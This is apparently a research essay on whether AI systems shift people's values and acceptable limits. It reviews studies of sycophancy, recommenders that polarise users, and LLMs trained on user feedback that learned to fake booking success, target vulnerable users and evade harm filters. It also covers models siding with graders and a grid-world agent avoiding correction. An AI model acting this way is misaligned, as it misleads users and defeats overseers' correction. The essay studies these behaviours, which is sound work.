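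The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, too. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. But Conlon and Schwardmann think it also told people things they had not thought of, and that this outweighed the sycophancy. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations was 77 percent, and the gap was about the same as without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot. Current models therefore don't seem sycophantic enough to polarize decisions of this kind.

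The two studies are compatible. In both, people who talked to a more sycophantic AI stayed closer to their own side than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. But the studies compare the sycophantic AI with different things, and only Conlon and Schwardmann show where people would have been without AI. Their tasks also gave the chatbot something to teach, whereas in a personal quarrel it gets only one person's account, so there may be less to offset the flattery. Running the quarrel experiment with a group that talks to no AI would settle much of this, but nobody has done it yet.

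Political attitudes may be harder to move. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarized issues. In it, standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, but models explicitly made sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

Reducing polarization can still move a boundary. Suppose an AI moved the limits of the town's five residents a fifth of the way toward the middle one, from 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent to 24, 32, 40, 48 and 56. The majority line would stay at 40, but the share that everyone accepts would rise from 20 to 24, so a town that required unanimity would hand over more of its decisions. The highest share that anyone accepts would fall from 60 to 56.

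### A month of daily conversations

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on one that lasted 28 days. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and they could say yes to both.

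| Topic of the conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Members of the last group used ChatGPT just as regularly, but their preferences hardly changed, so what people talked about seems to matter more than how often they used the system. Within the groups, people were more likely to end up choosing an AI if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. This is only a correlation, since people who like talking to an AI about their feelings may give it more occasions to validate them.

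The groups differed at the start, with 31.6 percent choosing an AI in one and 20.2 percent in another. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap this large between groups of over 300 people. One possible reason is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the others dropped out, skipped daily tasks or surveys, or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to leave the group that had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference and still found a clear effect. Regression to the mean can't explain the effect either, because it would have lowered the percentage in the group that started highest.

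We don't know how people who quit because they disliked the conversations would have changed. The study also recorded what people said they would choose, but not whom they turned to when they needed to talk.

Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed data from 944 people. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one in future.

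Most of the difference arose because talking to a human made people more willing to choose one, which suggests a different emphasis from the paper's own. Among people who went on to talk to an AI, 67.7 percent had chosen an AI beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among those who went on to talk to a stranger, the share fell by almost 17 points from 62.2 percent. The people who talked to strangers had expected them to be more judgmental than they were. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI could change people's preferences partly by replacing conversations that would have corrected their expectations of other people.

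*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to a similar effect in people who completed 12 sessions with a chatbot over three weeks.

### Ratings and limits

Most of these studies measured how far a rating or an opinion moved. To know whether a boundary moved, we also need to know where people draw the line. In the Hong Kong experiment, arguments for leniency lowered the average immorality rating from 7.49 to 6.97 over two weeks. If people tolerate anything they rate below 7, the average situation became just tolerable, but if their cutoff is 6, it stayed intolerable. Teng and colleagues did not ask participants what they would tolerate, but punishment ratings stayed steady, which is a reason to doubt that participants became much more tolerant.

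A rating can also change because the person uses the scale differently. If a chatbot mentions much worse cases, someone may save the high numbers for those and give a lower one to a teacher hitting a student with a ruler, while still wanting the school to stop it.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring a boundary, because someone who decides they were in the right has accepted conduct they might otherwise have apologized for. But each person judged only one conflict, so we don't know how much worse their conduct would have had to be before they condemned it.

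Shi and colleagues studied how people choose between an AI and a human. That choice most resembles the town's decision, because both are about what role to give an AI. Here too, people's preferences can change while what they find acceptable stays the same. A person who begins to choose an AI for personal matters may have found it acceptable all along but previously preferred humans.

In a few of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people did have to state a limit. In one, they stated the smallest guaranteed payment they would accept in place of a lottery ticket. In another, they stated the smallest payment they would accept instead of a one-ton carbon offset, though the question's wording seems to have led people to reverse their answers. These were limits on prices, and people gave them within minutes of talking to the chatbot.

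Researchers could test the town's question directly by showing residents shares from 0 to 100 percent and asking which ones they would accept, both before they talk to an AI and several months afterwards. They would randomly assign each resident to an AI that argued for a larger share, argued for a smaller one or talked about something else. Residents would need to judge both low and high shares so that researchers could tell whether their region of acceptable outcomes had widened or shifted.

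## Do AI systems trained on human approval learn to change the people who approve?

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which way the AI would push people or how much it would flatter them. Developers seldom give such instructions. Many instead train systems on people's approval, and a system trained this way could get more approval by changing the people who give it. Whether training teaches systems to do this is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it.

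Suppose the town's AI writes a weekly report on its work, and its developer trains it on the residents' ratings. The AI might learn to please residents by writing what they already like to hear, to mislead them by leaving out a failed bus contract, or to change them lastingly by making them stop caring whether buses run on time. All three raise the ratings, so we can't tell from rising ratings which one the AI has learned.

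### Recommender systems

The earliest experiments used recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos that people see. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, which it can do by changing their interests or driving some of them away. A system can have this incentive to change users without learning to act on it, for example if it learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation.

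Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step. They trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, and with ordinary training it defected, as expected. When they added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, the agents often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time and survived, even though none had been trained to look ahead. In a toy news recommender, the same method raised accuracy and made users' interests change faster and further.

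*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. It compares a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The paper scores both by the users' preferences at each moment, by the preferences they started with, and by those they would have developed from seeing random recommendations.

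| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender performed best when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, and worst by the other two standards. It had shifted users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable, which let it get more engagement.

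*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports a similar result for political content. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users early on, because they then clicked more reliably on recommendations that matched their new views. The algorithm observes users' clicks but not their opinions. It needs no theory of persuasion to learn this strategy, only the pattern that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

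These studies show that ordinary learning algorithms can learn to change the judge when this is possible and increases their reward. They don't show how often it is possible, because in each case the researchers decided how the simulated users would change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a system optimizing for long-term reward would act on its incentive to change users.

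### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Language models can influence people in many more ways than a list of articles can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down. The users were simulated by other language models. There were four kinds of conversation:

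| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
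| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |

Encouraging a wish or agreeing with a political view pleases the user who judges the system, and inventing a booking misleads that user. Talking someone out of a trip comes closer to changing the judge, because a user who no longer wants to go won't mind having no ticket. But this change concerns a single wish in a two-turn conversation. The harmful advice also works partly by changing what happens to the user before the next rating, but the researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation, and they call that setup unrealistic.

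Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This strategy influenced what users wanted and was harder for the filter to detect. When only 2 percent of the simulated users in the therapy task rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

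The prediction that systems planning further ahead will do more to change people remains untested. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm compared with runs of one or two steps. But training was unstable in the longer runs, so they suspect their method was too weak to find strategies that depend on changing people.

The study had no real users, but a milder problem has occurred with real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

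### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Developers also train models on the judgments of paid evaluators, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually a separate reward model learns to predict what evaluators like, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model better or just more convincing. The models in the study answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

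People approved the models' work more often after training, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. The share of wrong answers about the stories that people approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

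Many researchers cited this as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead. But a later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The software had cut the stories so short that, in 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model could only guess the answer and argue well for it. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how good the argument was.

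The reviewers reran one of the three setups with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. This isn't a complete refutation, because they did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems. When they used the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text can't be the whole explanation. Wen's team replied that judges with limited information are realistic, because people often lack the time to check.

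I think both sides are partly right. Real people did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, but that training gave the model little chance to earn reward by being honest. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, training made the model more accurate. So the danger is greatest on tasks that nobody can check well, and those may become more common as people give AI harder work.

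The study doesn't show that anyone's standards changed. When Wen and colleagues say that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, they mean that the outputs became harder to judge. They did not test whether the evaluators became worse at judging anything else. The models also had no opportunity to learn to change people, because their training used a fixed automatic reward throughout.

### Ratings of real conversations

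The best evidence on people who use AI in daily life comes from *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which they say arises when users delegate moral judgments, and their understanding of their own values, to the AI. The AI's values could then override the user's.

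A language model rated each conversation from none to severe. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of values. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically hands over their moral judgment. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. The severe rate corresponds to roughly 700 conversations in the sample.

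These rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate". When severe cases are this rare, even a few errors in a thousand could change the estimate a lot.

Users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answer, so the conversations don't look like a deliberate effort by Claude to change anyone. Claude often answered by calling a partner toxic or telling the user to leave, without asking what the user cared about.

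Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. But their method relied on signs, such as regret, that appeared within the same conversation. A person who had fully adopted the AI's values would have nothing to regret, so the method is least likely to detect the most complete changes.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments received a higher share of thumbs up than average, but the share fell below average when there were signs that the distortion had happened. People who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more thumbs up than average. Training directly on these ratings could therefore reward an AI for taking over people's moral judgment, at least until they noticed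 and disliked it. The comparison can't show that the verdicts caused the high ratings, because we don't know how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer.

Developers can train on scores from a preference model instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large subsets. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment, so this preference model neither pushed Claude toward the behavior nor discouraged it.

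### When people choose the flattering system

Flattering systems can also spread because people choose them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment from May 2026 in which 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

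If a company tests these three versions and releases the most popular, everyone gets the sycophantic one, including the 45.4 percent who preferred another. This can happen even if none of the systems has goals and the company doesn't intend to flatter anyone.

Selection could favor changing people, too. A company that keeps whichever version brings the most users back after a month favors useful versions, but also versions that make people want more of what they offer. This resembles the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. Some evidence suggests that a popular version can have such an effect. In the same paper's three-week experiment, people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but their preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Nobody has yet followed the whole loop, in which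 a company selects a version, the version changes its users, and the changed users influence the next selection.

### Siding with the grader

A model may please a judge out of a habit that training rewarded, or because of what it believes the judge wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Finally, they gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

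| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. In 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more suggestible.

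These were unreleased versions and the grader was a program, so we can't infer from the result how a finished product treats people. The result is still relevant because a system that deliberately changes its judges must first distinguish what they reward from what it was asked to do, and Højmark and colleagues show that training can make a model sensitive to this difference. But the model adapted its behavior to the grader's standard, and the experiment gave no evidence that it tried to change that standard.

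### An experiment on changing the judge

There is good evidence that AI systems trained on human approval learn to please the people who judge them. The evidence that they also learn to mislead those people is only partial, and comes from simulations and a human study whose setup is disputed. The claim that they learn to change people's values to win later approval is mostly an inference from incentives, supported by simulations in which researchers decided how people change.

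Common training methods may give a system little chance to learn to change the people who approve its outputs. To learn this, the system has to influence a person, receive that person's later approval, and have training credit the approval to the earlier influence. A fixed reward model scores outputs the same way throughout training, and a single short conversation leaves little time to change a person's judgment. An assistant would meet all three conditions if it remembered its users and its developer trained it on their satisfaction over months.

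Researchers could test this with something harmless, such as taste in parks. AIs would talk to volunteers every week for several months and design parks for them. In one group, training would reward the AIs when volunteers approved of their designs at the end. In the other, it would reward designs that matched what each volunteer had wanted at the start, so the AIs would gain nothing by changing anyone's taste. As in Armstrong's test with varied rewards, lawns would be easier to design for half the AIs in each group, and meadows for the other half. If training on approval teaches AIs to change their judges, volunteers' tastes should drift toward whatever is easier for their AI to design, and more so in the first group.

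The researchers would ask volunteers which parks they find acceptable at the start, at the end and some months later, without the AI present. Before the last two surveys, they would correct anything false or misleading the AI had said. If 14 percent of volunteers would change sides anyway, as with the sacrificial dilemmas, detecting a rise to 20 percent would take about 600 people in each of two groups, by the usual statistical standards. Each group would also need several separately trained AIs, since a single one might have learned something unusual by chance.

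If the volunteers' tastes did drift, the method of Højmark and colleagues could help show whether the AI was changing them to win approval. Researchers would train one copy of the AI to believe that the volunteers' final ratings count and another to believe that they don't. If only the first copy kept pushing its volunteers toward lawns, its influence would depend on the approval it expected.

If tastes did not drift, the training method might have been too weak for the AI to learn to change them, as Williams and colleagues suspected of their longer runs. The researchers should first try the same method on simulated volunteers whose tastes are easy to change. If the AI doesn't learn to change those tastes, we would learn very little from its failure to change real people's.

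## Can the boundary be held fixed by choosing whose judgment counts?

In one group of the parks experiment, the AIs' designs would be scored in training by each volunteer's initial taste. Designers of AI systems for everyday use could likewise decide in advance whose judgment a system has to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice, each applied to a single person whose state of mind, θ, can change.

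To see how the rules differ, suppose the town's AI runs for ten years and makes the largest share of decisions that the rule allows. At the start, a majority of residents accepts the AI making up to 40 percent of decisions. A news campaign would raise that limit to 55 percent. If the town had never had an AI, residents would have read about other towns and come to accept 45 percent by the tenth year.

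In the table, rₜ(θ) is the reward that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

| Whose judgment counts | What the AI maximizes | Town's share in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Sum of rₜ(θₜ) | 55 |
| The person at the end | Sum of rₜ(θ_H) | 55 |
| The person at each moment, without planning ahead | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | 40 or more |
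| The person at the start | Sum of rₜ(θ₀) | 40 |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Sum of rₜ(θ), averaged over the θ expected at step t without the AI | 45 |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Sum of rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ unchanged | From 0 to 45 |
| One privileged state of mind, θ* | Sum of rₜ(θ*) | Depends on θ* |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | No single sum; every θ must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Possibly 0 |

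### Judging by people as they are now, or as they end up

The first rule is the real-time reward, which can reward an AI for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It can even favor influence that a person opposes in every state of mind. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, they rate being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. Over ten steps, an AI that leaves the person alone earns 50, while one that influences them on every step except the last earns 185.

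This happens because the rule adds up ratings from different states of mind as if they were on the same scale. If Bob dreads becoming a believer, he could rate the conspiracy theories far below −100, but Bob the believer could then raise his own rating to offset it, and the two could keep making their ratings more extreme forever.

People often understand their choices better in hindsight, which is one reason to let the person judge everything at the end. But in the town, this rule would let the residents of year ten judge all ten years. If the AI could count on its campaign working by then, it could take 55 percent in the first year, while a majority still refused. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this rule, since people compare the outputs after reading them.

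Not planning ahead rules out slow campaigns of influence, but not influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's system seemed to plan only a single step, choosing each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. But if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, the system's predictions come to include the effects of the videos it will show later. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under idealized conditions, the system ends up choosing as if it had planned the whole session.

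### Judging by people as they were at the start

Using the residents' initial judgment keeps the limit at 40, so no later campaign can raise it. But the limit also stays at 40 if the residents find a reliable way to check the AI's decisions and would now accept 50 for that good reason.

This is a form of lock-in, which means holding people's standards, or the AI's target, at an earlier state so that later changes of mind no longer count. The term comes from discussions of whole societies, but Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person whom an AI keeps in one state of mind. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the AI starts, the AI does best under the initial rule by continuing to show them to him. If he stopped believing them by chance, the AI would do best by persuading him again, whatever he wanted by then.

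The AI may also have to interfere with people to keep them from changing. In the cooking game, a player who cares only about plates might pick up an onion because it is on the way, and start to enjoy carrying onions. That new enjoyment doesn't count under the initial rule, so a robot following the rule has a reason to keep the player away from onions. Updating the rule from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because Bob the believer would probably ask for more conspiracy theories at every update.

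An AI serving only a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

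If we judge by Derek's initial ambition, the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as possible. He then rates his life at −10 per step, but his new opinion doesn't count. The AI has changed his state of mind by giving him what he originally wanted. Nobody deceived him, and he knew poetry might make him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues point out that the example can be altered to make the later person arbitrarily miserable.

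Some other rules do no better. If Derek's judgment at the end is the one that counts, the best policy encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he recovers his ambition and approves of his years as a poet. Under the real-time rule, which works out badly for Bob, the best policy leaves Derek alone because his later unhappiness counts.

### Ignoring changes in the standard

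An AI that scores its plans by the current standard may try to stop people from changing that standard later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study how to prevent this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, their agents evaluate all future states by the reward function in force at that step. The agents' behavior then depends on whether they take into account that a different reward function may guide their later actions.

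They illustrate this with a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. It can also avoid the user, or step on squares that change the reward function directly.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it receives | Makes both objects count as good, then collects both |
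| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The agent that plans for changes protects its mistake from correction, because once corrected it would stop collecting rocks. In the town, an AI that plans for changes might hide news of failures elsewhere so that residents don't lower their limit. An AI that ignores changes has no reason to hide the news or run a campaign.

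Everitt and colleagues prove this last result under two assumptions. The reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force later. The reward function must also be "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. The second assumption is reasonable for a reward function stored in a computer file, but not for human values, because people act on them. Suppose the AI's standard is the residents' current wish for full buses. Making residents love buses would lead them to ride more, which would raise the AI's score even if their new opinion never counted.

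Derek's case shows another risk. An AI that always used his current standard and ignored future changes would encourage him while he was ambitious, stop once he was unhappy, and start again if his ambition came back.

### Judging by people as they would have become

We could avoid lock-in without rewarding a campaign by using the judgment people would have reached if the AI had done nothing. The town's limit would then rise to 45 by year ten, as it would have without the AI. But the AI would get no credit for helping people improve their judgment beyond that point. The rule also fails in Derek's case. Without the AI he would have stayed ambitious, so only his ambitious judgment would count, and the AI would push him into poetry.

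A stricter rule allows the AI to use only policies under which people's states of mind develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it may leave the AI with almost nothing it is allowed to do. If the town's AI ran the buses well, for example, residents would come to trust it more, and the rule forbids that change.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose something in between. They would let an AI affect people's values but give it nothing to gain from doing so. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. To evaluate an action a, the AI calculates the reward it would get if it took that action while the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have under some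 default action ā:

score of a = U(a, Z under ā)

This calculation excludes any benefit that comes from changing Z. Their main result is that an AI trained to maximize this score has no incentive to control Z.

In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short route, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

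The town's AI would reason similarly about a campaign that lowers its score by one point. It would use the default limit, which is 40 in the first year, whether or not it campaigned. It would score 39 if it campaigned and 40 if it didn't, so it wouldn't campaign. The method also solves the problem with the buses, since the AI would predict passenger numbers as if nobody's love of buses had changed.

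The limit can still move as a side effect. If residents get used to the AI and their limits rise by two points a year, an AI that starts each year's calculation from the current limit will be using a limit of 60 percent after ten years, as in the earlier example. It would treat the higher limit much as the other agent treats the person who fell into the river.

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world "stable" if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and their method is safe only when the delicate part is stable. They tested the method on a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same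 topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already withstand pressure from many directions, though they acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove. Their suggestion is less reassuring if most people use the same AI system.

### Learning a standard without choosing the answer

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows what the residents think. In practice it has to find out, and it may be able to affect the answer without changing anybody's mind. Suppose it will adopt the limit of the first resident it asks. If it already knows that one resident accepts 60 and another accepts only 20, it can choose its own limit by choosing whom to ask.

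*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the AI's policy can change, on average, which reward function the AI learns. The process in the town is unriggable only if the AI's expected estimate of the limit is the same no matter whom it asks or whether it campaigns.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1, and the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 if it asks its father. Yet asking the father would have given a better result by both standards, 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead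 of 0 by the doctor's. The child gives that up in order to choose which standard applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of behavior under some relabeling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does.

However, being unriggable is not quite enough. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays White or Black in a chess game it is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The chance that its goal will be a win for White is one half whether or not it makes this switch, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

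The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The right reward function R must then depend only on facts about the world that the AI is in, μ, and the AI's observations can only help it work out which world that is:

P(R | observations) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | observations)

If both parents always agree, for example, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues show that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is true in a weaker sense. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same reward function on average, and therefore the same best behavior, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart can involve strange goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

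They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an AI to maximize whatever reward somebody will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write the message itself. If we instead tell it to maximize what would have been in the envelope had we never turned it on, it learns nothing about the right answer by writing its own message. In the town, the AI would have to estimate the limit that residents would have reached without it, which is 45.

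Everitt and colleagues note that an AI that can't influence the answer might still forcefully interrogate people about their preferences to learn it. It might also ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined world without the AI.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while the AI is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. This may be the biggest difficulty for the town. The residents would probably want to be able to amend their charter after discovering a mistake, but an AI that could persuade them to amend it could then change its own goal. To prevent this, the designers would have to get a great deal right in advance.

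### Is there an uninfluenced judgment to use?

Several of these methods depend on what people would think if the AI had left them alone. Some kinds of influence are easy to exclude, such as terrifying people, addicting them or lying to them about basic facts, because others can often see the damage. But excluding these doesn't leave one original set of human values, because, as Koons argued, nobody's dispositions are untouched by upbringing. The closest thing to a natural human upbringing might be life in a Paleolithic band of hunter-gatherers, but even those bands probably had very different cultures, and their members had no views on modern questions such as the use of AI in local government.

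We could base the boundary on the values people would have in a world like ours but without AI, but nobody can survey people in a world that doesn't exist. The town might use a neighboring town as a comparison, but only until that town gets an AI too. A world that had deliberately kept AI out would also differ from ours in other ways. Its people would probably be more cautious about new technology, for instance, so their lower limit would partly reflect that caution.

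Another option is to use people's values from just before advanced AI arrived. These are well recorded, and no later AI can change what people thought then. But those people had little or no experience of the choices that came later. Residents who set a limit of 40 percent for an AI that runs buses and issues permits did not consider whether it should decide who may edit their children's genes or connect their own brains to a computer. Somebody has to decide how the old standard applies to these new cases, and that decision may matter more than the standard itself.

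Averaging people's judgments over a long period only delays the change. If the town's limit rises two points every year, its average over the past ten years also rises two points a year, staying about ten points behind.

The path-specific method is also technically difficult because it needs to separate an action's effect through people's values from its effect through everything else. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't do this, so a designer also needs extra assumptions or a good simulator. For a town, that simulator would have to predict how the residents would have changed their minds over several years.

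### Coherent extrapolated volition

The designers could stop looking for uninfluenced people and choose one standard they think is right. If the town chose the judgment of its most cautious resident on the first day, the limit would stay at 20. But we would need a reason to prefer that resident. The usual answer is to choose an idealized judge instead.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on these wishes where they converge and fit together, and it would have to extrapolate and interpret them in the way we would want. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for an AI's development, not a permanent rule.

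Whether the AI's influence affects the extrapolation depends first on when the extrapolation begins. If the AI extrapolates from the residents as they are after a campaign, the campaign may affect the result, as it could under a full-information theory. The AI could avoid this by starting from a record of the residents made before it did anything. Because that record would be fixed, any mistakes or gaps in it would affect the results for a long time.

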